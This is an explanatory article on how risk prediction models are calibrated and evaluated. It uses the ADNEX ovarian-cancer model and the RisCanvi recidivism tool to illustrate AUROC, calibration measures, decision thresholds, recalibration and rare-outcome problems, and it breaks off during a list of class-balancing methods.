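# Calibration of risk estimates in medicine and sentencing, and whether an estimate can be correct for each individual

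## Risk estimates in treatment and sentencing decisions

A risk estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that a statistical model gives one person as the probability of an event, such as an ovarian tumour being malignant or a prisoner reoffending after release. This number is the person's score, S. The outcome, Y, equals 1 if the event happens to that person and 0 if it does not. The model learns from the records of earlier patients or prisoners whose outcomes are known, then turns the facts about a new person into a score. Doctors use scores to choose between treatments. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how US court officials use scores based on inputs such as criminal history and age at first offence to make decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

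Much of the difficulty with risk estimates arises because a score is based on evidence from many people but is used to make a decision about one person. Two tools now in use, one in gynaecology clinics and one in a prison system, illustrate this problem.

### ADNEX: is this tumour malignant?

ADNEX, short for Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa, estimates before surgery the probability that a mass on or near a woman's ovary is malignant. The International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group, a research collaboration, built the model on data from 5,909 women at 24 centres in 10 countries, all of whom went on to have surgery. *Evaluating the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery using the ADNEX model* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2014) lists its nine predictors. Three are clinical: the woman's age, whether the hospital is a specialist oncology centre, and her blood level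 of CA-125, a protein often raised in ovarian cancer. The other six come from the ultrasound scan: the diameter of the mass, the proportion of it that is solid, the number of small projections into it, whether it has more than ten cyst compartments, whether it casts acoustic shadows, and whether there is fluid in the abdomen.

ADNEX gives five probabilities, one for a benign tumour and four for different kinds of malignancy. The paper works through the case of a 55-year-old woman at an oncology centre. Her probabilities are 37.4% for a borderline tumour (a kind that surgeons can treat less aggressively than an invasive cancer), 10.8% for stage I cancer, 8.4% for a later stage and 11.0% for a cancer that has spread to the ovary from elsewhere. Her total risk of malignancy is therefore 67.6%. ADNEX can also be used without the CA-125 blood test, and if her result were missing, her total risk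 would be 80.8%, even though the tumour would be the same.

A gynaecologist usually reads the score and decides what happens next. At an oncology centre, the choice may be between advanced and conservative surgery; elsewhere, it is whether to refer the woman to an oncology centre. Some women with benign masses need only follow-up scans. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024), in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, report that national guidelines in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden include ADNEX and that manufacturers have begun to build it into ultrasound machines. Four European and international societies also recommend it, but their joint statement, *ESGO/ISUOG/IOTA/ESGE Consensus Statement on preoperative diagnosis of ovarian tumours* (Timmerman, Planchamp and colleagues, 2021), adds that no single diagnostic method should determine a patient's care.

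### RisCanvi: will this prisoner reoffend?

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi, whose name joins the Catalan words for "risk" and "change", since 2009. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), the tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner. Twenty are static, such as a history of violence or the age at which the person began offending. The other 23 are dynamic, meaning they can change during the sentence, such as education, drug dependence, family support and friendships with other offenders. A logistic regression produces the score by adding up the facts with weights and converting the total into a probability. Cut-offs then sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk. The people who act on RisCanvi therefore work mainly with a risk level, whereas a gynaecologist using ADNEX sees a percentage.

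El País (2021) reported that roughly 800 psychologists, lawyers, criminologists, educators and social workers operate RisCanvi. Their evaluations inform decisions on parole, the strictness of a prisoner's regime, and rehabilitation programmes. Desmarais (2024) explains in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that a judge considering a parole request receives a report on the prisoner that includes RisCanvi's conclusions. Justice professionals make the decisions and are free to disagree with the tool, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* notes that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose release.

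Every prisoner is supposed to get a new evaluation every six months, but the gaps are often longer. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Complete evaluations can be counted on only near the end of a sentence, partly because the law in Catalonia requires one before release. Spanish prison law also requires a final report with a "probability judgment" on how that individual will behave.

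### What the records count as the outcome

A model can only learn to predict the outcome that was recorded. For ADNEX, the recorded outcome is close to the true one, because a surgeon removed the mass and a pathologist who had not seen the ultrasound results examined the tissue. Researchers need a substitute when patients do not have surgery. In *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, a study of 966 Danish patients, Karlsen, Dreisler and colleagues (2026) counted a mass as benign if it was not removed and at least twelve months of follow-up gave no reason to suspect cancer. Even when tissue is examined, the recorded outcome depends partly on convention. ADNEX counts borderline tumours as malignant, and they make up more than half of the 67.6% in the worked example.

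Nobody in criminal justice can confirm an outcome the way a pathologist confirms a diagnosis. Offending is seen only through what police and courts do about it, so every label is a proxy. Several tools, including COMPAS in the United States, learn from rearrests. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction, and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on arrests can reproduce and reinforce the difference. RisCanvi uses a stricter label, which is 1 if the person is sentenced to prison and enters prison to serve that sentence within five years of release. This leaves out unsolved crimes and crimes that a court punished in some other way. Returning to prison doesn't prove reoffending either, because courts are slow and some people return for a crime they committed before their first term. Officials have to apply complicated legal rules to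 exclude those cases. A RisCanvi score is therefore at best a probability of reimprisonment, and treating it as a probability of crime requires a further assumption.

### Ranking people and stating their risks

The base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome, can vary a great deal from place to place. Karlsen and colleagues found malignant or borderline tumours in 8% of the women at general gynaecology sites and 44% of those at the specialist centre. In the Catalan data, which cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of people returned to prison under RisCanvi's definition, as did half of those under 30.

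A model that gave every released prisoner a score of 0.39 would be exactly right on average but would not help tell one prisoner from another. It would lack discrimination, which in this field means how well the scores rank people who have the outcome above people who do not, rather than prejudice. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reaches about 0.93 across the studies that Barreñada and colleagues pooled.

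The opposite failure is also possible, and a high AUROC does nothing to reveal it. Take four invented women, two with malignant tumours and two with benign ones:

| Woman | Tumour | Score | Score divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 80% | 0.80% |
| B | benign | 30% | 0.30% |
| C | malignant | 20% | 0.20% |
| D | benign | 5% | 0.05% |

A malignant case can be paired with a benign one in four ways. The scores correctly rank A above B, A above D and C above D, but wrongly rank C below B, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Dividing every score by 100 does not change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But a doctor who recommends advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more would recommend it to A, B and C using the original scores and to nobody using the new ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024)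 makes the same point about ADNEX. If its probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery, and the AUROC would not change. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies.

### From costs to a decision threshold

The 10% in that example is a decision threshold, the estimated probability at or above which the decision changes. It need not be arbitrary. Write B for the benefit of acting when the person has the outcome, and H for the harm of acting when the person does not, both in comparison with not acting. If the probability is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Acting is worthwhile as long as

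p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p/(1 − p) ≥ H/B.

The threshold t is the point at which the two sides are equal:

t/(1 − t) = H/B.

With t at 10%, the left side is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Anyone who adopts that threshold for ovarian surgery is treating the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of the same operation on a benign one. Among ten women who each have a 10% risk, one on average has a malignancy, so operating on all ten means accepting nine needless operations to treat one malignancy. Nine is the most the threshold accepts, because women with higher scores are more likely to have a malignancy. Do, Crisp and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage*, followed two NHS hospitals that sorted patients at 10%, using a simpler ultrasound rule instead of ADNEX in some early cases. Of 45 women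 in the high-risk group, 12 had a borderline or invasive tumour and another 12 had a benign result after surgery, a ratio of one to one, which is far below nine to one. Some of the rest were still awaiting an operation or a result.

Reasonable people weigh these harms differently. During preparation of the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians from different countries put the sensible range of thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless operations per malignancy, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. For referral from general hospitals in Denmark, Karlsen and colleagues suggest 15%, after comparing the tumours caught with the number of women referred. By the formula, that means accepting between five and six needless referrals for each correct one.

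The same arithmetic applies to parole. Refusing release to everyone with a risk of 40% or more would mean up to three needless refusals for every two people who would have reoffended. This trade-off is less comfortable than in surgery, where the same patient stands to gain or lose. In parole, an overestimate can harm the prisoner, while an underestimate can harm a future victim. The cut-offs built into RisCanvi largely determine how these harms are weighed. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led its design, told Desmarais that those in charge can adjust the balance between false positives and false negatives, and so how many people the system would release.

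This reasoning assumes that p is a real probability. If a model gives a 10% risk to women among whom only 5% have a malignancy, a surgeon who follows the 10% rule will accept 19 needless operations per cancer at the margin while believing that the limit is nine. This happens even if the rule correctly weighs needless operations against missed cancers.

### One person, one outcome

A single outcome cannot show whether a risk score was right. When a surgeon removes the mass from the 55-year-old woman with a 67.6% risk, the pathologist finds it either benign (Y = 0) or malignant (Y = 1). A benign result would not show that the score was wrong, since the model gave that result nearly one chance in three, and a malignant result would not show that it was right, since that result would be just as compatible with a score of 40% or 95%. Her case cannot be repeated. Likewise, a prisoner released on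 a given date either returns to prison within five years or does not.

Frequencies exist only in groups, so checking the score requires collecting many women with scores near 67.6% and counting the malignancies. This tests whether the score is correct for the group. A count of about 68 in every hundred would fit if each woman's risk was about 68%, but it would also fit if a finer test could have split each hundred into 68 women who were certain to have a malignancy and 32 who were certain not to.

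## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration extends the count of malignancies among women with scores near 67.6% to the whole range of scores. A model is calibrated in a given population if, for every score s that it produces,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

The vertical bar means "among people with", so calibration requires that 12% of the people with a score of 12% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so a model can be calibrated in one hospital and badly miscalibrated in another.

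Researchers often test for something weaker than this formula, and sometimes hope for something stronger. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration. Each level includes the requirements of the ones above it in this table:

| Level | What must hold | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the share of people with the outcome | Observed/expected ratio, calibration intercept |
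| Weak | In addition, scores are on average neither too extreme nor too modest | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Among people with score s, a share s has the outcome | Calibration plot, ECE, ICI, ECI |
| Strong | For every combination of predictor values, the score equals the share with the outcome | None that is practical |

The formula above describes the moderate level, which is what "calibration" means when nobody names a level.

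ADNEX provides a real example of nearly every measure. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues applied it to 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour. Hospitals recruited these women between 2015 and 2019, after data collection for the model had ended. A total of 434 women (49%) had a malignancy.

### Mean calibration: the overall level of risk

The simplest check compares two totals. Adding up everyone's scores gives the number of events to expect if the scores are right, since ten women with a score of 10% should have one malignancy between them. The observed/expected ratio is

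O:E = (number of people with the outcome) / (sum of all scores).

The scores are too low on average if the ratio is above 1, and too high if it is below 1. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). The scores added up to about 353 expected malignancies, an average risk of about 40%, but 434 of the women, or 49%, had a malignant tumour.

Other models' predictions have been much further off. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery. As patients and surgical practice changed, its predicted mortality became more than double the observed mortality, an O:E ratio below 0.5. Its successor, EuroSCORE II, was much better calibrated.

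A model that ranks people well can still give risk estimates that are too high or too low overall, which affects who gets treatment. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham scores were too high. At a threshold of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under QRISK2, compared with 206 under Framingham.

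Statisticians also measure the overall error on the scale that logistic regression uses. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The calibration intercept is the number a that best fits the equation

logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(S)

to the validation data. Zero is ideal, and a positive number means that the scores are too low. For ADNEX the intercept was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). Since e^0.81 is about 2.25, the women's odds of malignancy were typically about 2.25 times what their scores implied. A score of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 1 to 4, or a risk of 20%. A surgeon who followed the 10% rule would therefore have recommended conservative surgery to some women whose risk was close to 20%.

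Both measures can miss errors in opposite directions, because these cancel out. Suppose a model gives a score of 80% to 100 people, of whom 60 have the outcome, and a score of 20% to another 100, of whom 40 have it. The scores add up to 100 expected events and 100 occur, so the O:E ratio is 1 and the intercept is 0, even though each score differs from the observed rate by 20 percentage points.

### Weak calibration: the spread of the scores

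The scores in that example are too extreme. The calibration slope detects this. It is the number β in

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × logit(S),

and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that high scores are too high and low scores too low; in the invented example it is about 0.29. A slope above 1 means that the scores stay too close to the base rate. A model is weakly calibrated if the slope is 1 and the calibration intercept, which statisticians estimate with the slope fixed at 1, is 0.

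Slopes below 1 are common because of overfitting. A model that is too complex for the amount of data fits chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the scores were both too extreme and too high. The disease was more common in the Innsbruck patients (44%) than in the original ones (31%), so from the base rates alone one would have expected the scores to be too low overall.

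The slope for ADNEX was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), which is compatible with 1. A surgeon can conclude from the slope and intercept together that the spread of the scores was about right but that the scores were too low overall.

The calibration intercept and slope describe only a straight line on the log-odds scale, and the true relationship may be curved. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues generated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the biomarker's raw value. The intercept and slope were perfect, but a more flexible curve showed that the scores were wrong. Standard logistic regression always produces a perfect intercept and slope on its own training data, even if the model has the wrong form. Researchers therefore need new patients, or a statistical correction for overfitting, to learn anything from the intercept and slope.

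### Moderate calibration: plots

A calibration plot has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion of people with the outcome on the vertical axis. If a model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the scores are too low.

Very few people have exactly the same score, so the observed proportion at 67.6% has to come partly from women with similar scores. One solution is to divide people into groups by score (often ten groups of equal size) and plot one point per group. The other is to fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes, using local regression (loess) or splines, which are polynomial pieces joined end to end. CalibrationCurves, a free package for the statistical language R (available on CRAN), draws both smoothed curves and the straight line based on the intercept and slope.

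Grouping loses information, because people with quite different scores can end up in one group and their errors can cancel out. The result also changes with the number of groups. Smoothing avoids grouping, but its result depends on how much the analyst smooths. Both methods need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it, after finding that curves from 100 simulated patients were unstable.

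The ADNEX validation meets that standard, with 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours. The smoothed curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the scores were too low for women at low, medium and high risk.

Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, tested the version of ADNEX without the CA-125 blood test on a different set of patients, 2,489 women at 17 hospitals. The combined curve again suggested that the scores were too low. But the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across centres, even after the researchers had merged a few small ones, and an earlier validation on the same data had found important differences in the model's performance between centres. A combined curve can therefore be a poor guide to any single hospital. Barreñada and colleagues propose methods that draw a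 curve for each centre and a band showing where a new hospital's curve would probably fall.

### Reducing the plot to one number

Researchers who want to compare many models often summarise the plot. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed proportion, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (people in group / all people) × |average score − observed proportion|.

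Here is an invented validation with 1,000 people in five groups:

| People | Average score | Events | Observed proportion | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 32 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 20% | 50 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 150 | 40% | 60 | 40% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 150 | 60% | 78 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 90% | 80 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.044, so the scores are off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The O:E ratio does not show this error. It equals 1, because the scores add up to 300 events and 300 occurred. The low scores are too low and the high ones too high, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.74.

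The ECE depends heavily on the grouping. If an analyst merged the three middle groups, the merged group would have 188 events against a predicted 190, and the ECE would drop to 0.024 without any change in the scores. Chance raises the ECE, because random gaps between predicted and observed rates count as errors in either direction. When Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each and gave every person the correct probability, the average ECE was still 0.033.

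Two other summaries use the smoothed curve instead of groups. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute distance between a person's score and the curve:

ICI = average of |S − o|,

where o is the height of the curve at that person's score. The estimated calibration index (ECI) averages the squared distances, (S − o)², so large errors count for more. In the 2024 guidance, the authors also divide the ECI by its value for a model with no ability to discriminate. Both indices depend on the choice of smoother.

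ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091, an ICI of 0.094 and an ECI of 0.105. On average, a woman's score was about nine percentage points away from the observed proportion. A surgeon could not tell from these numbers alone whether to expect more or fewer cancers than the scores imply. The plot shows the direction of the error, and so does a comparison of averages. The mean score was nine points below the share of malignant tumours, so nearly all of the error was underestimation.

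### Why statisticians discourage the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Many medical papers instead report the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a significance test that also sorts people into groups by score. For each group, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected number of events and divides it by the variance that chance would produce. The analyst then adds up the results. A large total gives a small p-value, which is evidence against calibration.

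For the five groups above, the test gives a total of 25.8 and a p-value of about 0.0001. Suppose the validation had included only 100 people, in groups of 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10, with the proportions of events kept as close as possible to the originals (3, 5, 6, 8 and 8 people). The total would be 2.2 and the p-value about 0.8. The scores are just as wrong as before, but they would easily pass the test in this smaller study. In a very large study, scores with only a trivial error would fail. The p-value also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, or by how much. Van Calster and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers stop using the test to assess calibration, and the 2024 guidance calls it outdated.

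The test is still used. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding in the upper gut, applies it to 17 ways of predicting death and accepts calibration as good when the p-value is above 0.05. A high p-value cannot support that conclusion, because there may have been too few patients to detect poor calibration.

### A calibrated score that is useless

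Suppose a hospital gave each of the 894 women in the ADNEX validation a score of 49%. Since 49% of them had a malignancy, the scores satisfy P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s. Apart from rounding, the O:E ratio is 1 and the ECE is 0. The calibration plot has a single point on the diagonal.

But these scores, like a score of 0.39 for every released prisoner, don't help distinguish one person from another. Their AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.91 for the real ADNEX scores. Their ECE is lower, however, so anyone choosing by ECE would choose them over the real scores.

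This example also casts doubt on one detail of the 2024 guidance, where Van Calster and colleagues classify the ECE and ICI as strictly proper measures. A measure is proper if no set of scores has a better expected value than the correct probabilities, and strictly proper if every other set does worse. Giving everyone the base rate also results in an ECE and ICI of 0, so neither measure can be strictly proper under this definition.

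### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. Both compare each person's score directly with the outcome, and lower values are better:

Brier score = average of (S − Y)²

Log loss = average of −[Y × ln(S) + (1 − Y) × ln(1 − S)]

Squaring the differences matters because it makes the expected error smallest when the score equals the group's actual rate. In a group where 30% have the outcome, the expected absolute difference for a score S is 0.3 × (1 − S) + 0.7 × S, or 0.3 + 0.4 × S. This is smallest when S is 0, so a model would do best by rating the outcome as impossible. The expected squared difference is 0.3 × (1 − S)² + 0.7 × S², which is smallest when S is 0.3.

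Log loss also favours the correct probability but penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. If a woman with a score of 1% has a malignancy, her case adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log loss total. If her score were 0.01%, the Brier penalty would rise only to about 1, while the log loss would double to 9.2.

The five-group table shows how the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. If everyone has exactly the average score of their group, the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

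- the average squared gap between score and observed proportion, which is 0.003
- the average of o × (1 − o), where o is the observed proportion in a person's group, which is 0.156.

The sum is 0.159. The squared gap measures miscalibration. The other part shrinks as the groups' observed proportions approach 0% or 100%, that is, as the scores separate people better. If everyone got the base rate of 30% instead, the gap would be zero, but the other part would rise to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The imperfect model therefore does better than the useless one on the Brier score but worse on the ECE.

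The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which one caused it. The score is also hard to interpret by itself, since predicting the base rate for everyone gives 0.25 when half the people have the outcome and about 0.01 when 1% do. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the Brier score by the score from predicting the base rate, and subtracting the result from 1. ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133 and a scaled score of 0.47, so its squared error was 47% lower than if everyone had been given the base rate.

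### Recalibrating ADNEX

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores after training so that they match the frequencies in a new setting. The simplest form corrects the overall level by adding the calibration intercept to everyone's log-odds. Logistic recalibration also corrects the spread, by estimating α and β in the slope equation above and using that equation to compute new scores. Platt scaling, a standard method in machine learning, is very similar.

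Isotonic regression replaces the scores with the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever going down as the original score goes up, rather than assuming a straight line. If 30% of the people in one score band had the outcome but only 26% in the next band up, it would merge the two bands and give everyone in them the combined rate. It needs more data than fitting a straight line, because with few people the steps follow chance variation. When none of these adjustments is enough, researchers can re-estimate the whole model on patients from the new setting.

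Van Calster and colleagues used logistic recalibration on the 894 women, with these results:

| Measure | Ideal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| ICI | 0 | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | lower is better | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss (total for all women) | lower is better | 370 | 337 |
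| AUROC | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Correct classifications at a 10% threshold | – | 79% | 69% |

The values in the first three rows are perfect only because the researchers estimated α and β from the same women they used to measure the result. Testing whether the correction lasts would require new patients from similar hospitals. The AUROC stayed the same because logistic recalibration does not change the order of the scores.

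The fall in correct classifications is no cause for alarm, because that measure gives a missed cancer and a needless operation equal weight. With the original scores, 578 women were at or above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, 414 with a malignancy and 164 with a benign tumour, and 20 women with a malignancy were below it. Recalibration raised most of the scores, which put about 696 women above the threshold, 427 with a malignancy and 269 without, and left only 7 with a malignancy below it. The new scores caught 13 more malignancies but added 105 needless operations. That is about eight needless operations for each extra malignancy caught, just within the nine that a 10% threshold implies are acceptable.

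The original scores were clearly miscalibrated, but correcting them hardly changed the overall value of decisions at the 10% threshold. Net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error according to the surgeon's threshold, rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. The correction mattered more for what the surgeon could tell a patient about her risk.

### The 2025 recommendations

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) is the final version of the guidance. It was written by a group within STRATOS, an international initiative to improve statistical practice in observational research. The group assessed 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or assess decisions in a way that takes the consequences of errors into account. Seventeen measures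 met both criteria and fourteen met one. The F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning, met neither. All the measures that only count right and wrong classifications are improper unless the decision threshold is 50% or equal to the base rate. This explains the misleading fall in the last row of the ADNEX table.

The group considers four things essential in any report on a medical prediction model:

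- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, across a range of thresholds
- a plot of how the scores are distributed among people with and without the outcome.

In the distribution plot for ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had very low scores, while the scores of women with malignancies were more spread out.

In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues prefer smoothed calibration plots to grouped ones and want them to include confidence intervals. They regard the O:E ratio, intercept, slope, ECE, ICI and ECI as acceptable but optional, because each captures only part of what the plot shows. They take a similar view of the Brier score and log loss, which they consider more useful for comparing models on the same data than for judging one model. None of the four essential items tests for strong calibration.

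### Why strong calibration is out of reach

Strong calibration requires

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = S(x)

for every combination x of the predictors that the model uses. With ADNEX, a score of 20% would have to be right for 40-year-olds with large cystic masses and also for 70-year-olds with small solid ones, instead of being right only for everyone with that score taken together. A model can be perfectly calibrated at the moderate level and fail this test. Van Calster and colleagues constructed an example by exaggerating the effects of two predictors and understating those of two others. The calibration curve followed the diagonal, but the results for individual combinations were scattered on both sides of it. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting error grouping loss.

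A model is strongly calibrated only if it represents exactly how its predictors relate to the outcome. It needs the correct mathematical form, including every curved effect and every interaction in which the effect of one predictor depends on another. It also needs the correct weights, but weights estimated from a finite number of patients always contain some error. Van Calster and colleagues argue that aiming for strong calibration can make models worse, because it encourages researchers to overfit by adding complexity that the data cannot support.

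Strong calibration is almost as hard to check as it is to achieve. Researchers can draw separate calibration plots for subgroups, as the 2024 guidance does for ADNEX before and after menopause, but the groups become too small as the divisions get finer. In the 2016 simulations, this happened with only four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. In a validation sample of 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, so the observed proportion was 0% or 100%. Even with 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 more to test it, the points for the combinations did not line up on the plot's diagonal. They did so only with 10 million patients for each step and a model that already had the correct form. ADNEX has more than four predictors, some of them continuous, and its developers had data from fewer than 6,000 women.

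## Calibration when the outcome is rare

Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX validation had a malignancy. Many outcomes that doctors and courts try to predict are much rarer, such as suicide and violent crime by defendants awaiting trial. Rarity makes calibration harder to measure, because a validation study will include only a handful of people with high scores. Many researchers also respond to rarity by altering their training data so that the outcome looks common, which can make the scores far too high.

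### Why the usual averages look good

In an invented example, an outcome affects 1% of the 10,000 people in a validation study. The model gives 100 people a score of 40%, but only 20 of them have the outcome. It gives the other 9,900 a score of about 0.8%, which is correct because 80 of them have the outcome. The scores are therefore correct for 99% of people but twice as high as they should be for the 1% a doctor is most likely to treat.

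This mistake adds only 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, to the ECE. Before recalibration, ADNEX's scores near the 10% threshold were also wrong by a factor of about two, but its ECE was 0.091, about 45 times as high. The O:E ratio in the invented study is 0.83, which shows that the scores are too high overall but not that the whole error falls on one person in a hundred.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. If everyone gets the base rate p as their score, the Brier score is p × (1 − p), which shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer:

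| Base rate | Brier score if everyone gets the base rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 |

The invented model has a Brier score of 0.0099, which is very slightly worse than the score from telling all 10,000 people that their risk is 1%, so its scaled Brier score is just below zero. Its ordinary Brier score still looks excellent next to the 0.133 for ADNEX. Lowering the 40% scores to 20% would raise the scaled score to about 0.04 but barely change the ordinary Brier score.

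*MIRROR* (2026) gives a real example from radiology, where most of the findings that a model looks for appear in fewer than 5% of images. An image-recognition network had an average Brier score of 0.045 and an ECE of 0.018. A constant guess for each finding, made without looking at the image, would have had a Brier score only 0.0019 higher. Reporting the scaled score, or at least the score of the constant guess, would keep readers from taking the low Brier score as evidence that the network predicts well.

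### Few events among the people with high scores

In the invented study, 20 events among 100 people give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29% for the true rate, which rules out 40%. In a study of 1,000 people, only ten would have a score of 40%. If two of them had the outcome, the interval would run from about 3% to 56%, so the score of 40% would be consistent with the data.

The ECE would not help in the smaller study either, because the usual estimate of it tends to be too high, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. In this example, with 1,000 people and perfectly correct scores, chance alone would produce an estimated ECE of about 0.003, which is more than the 0.002 that comes from doubling the risk of the top 1%.

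A common rule for validation studies is to include at least 100 people with the outcome. At a base rate of 1%, that takes 10,000 people, and the 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues suggest for a calibration curve would take 20,000. These rules count events at every level of risk. In the invented study, 80 of the 100 events happen to people with low scores, so they don't help test whether an estimate of 40% is right. Counting the people whose scores are near the decision threshold is therefore also useful.

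In suicide prediction, there can be little evidence about the accuracy of the highest risk estimates. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and the 29 attempts to validate them on new patients. One of the best, OxMIS, estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will die by suicide within a year. In two validations it was well calibrated overall, but its estimates were somewhat too high for patients at greater risk. Only 1.3% of patients in the second validation had a score above 5%, too few to measure the error precisely. Another set of models estimates the risk of suicide in the 90 days after a clinic visit. These models overestimated the risk of death two- to four-fold among the 0.5% of visits with the highest scores, so a clinic that reserved its most intensive support for that group would have relied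 on the least accurate scores.

The choice of plot also affects how clearly errors show. If the groups have equal width (0% to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on), the lowest one contains 9,900 of the 10,000 people in the invented study. Groups of equal size divide the low-risk majority more finely and base every point on the same number of people. But the top tenth would then combine 100 people with a score of 40% and 900 with a score of 0.8%, giving an average score of 4.7% and an observed rate of 2.7%. A smoothed curve with a confidence interval, enlarged around the decision threshold, is more useful because it shows the error where the decision changes, and a wide interval indicates that there are too few people to judge.

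### How balancing the training data changes the scores

When an outcome affects 2% of people, a well-calibrated model will seldom give anyone a score above 50%. A program that predicts the outcome only when the score passes 50% will miss nearly every case and still be right about 98% of the time. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example with mammography data. A decision tree was about 97% accurate, but always predicting the more common class would have been 97.68% accurate.

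Many machine-learning researchers regard this as a problem with the data, which they call class imbalance, and they correct it before or during training. The usual methods are:

- Random undersampling, which discards people without the outcome until the two classes are the same size.
- Random oversampling, which duplicates people with the outcome.
- SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which invents new people with the outcome. It takes a real case, picks one of the five most similar cases, and places a new one at a random point between them. Between patients aged 60 and 70 with blood pressures of 120 and 140, it might create a 63-year-old with a blood pressure of 126.
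- Class weights, which leave the data alone but make errors on the rare class count for more during training.

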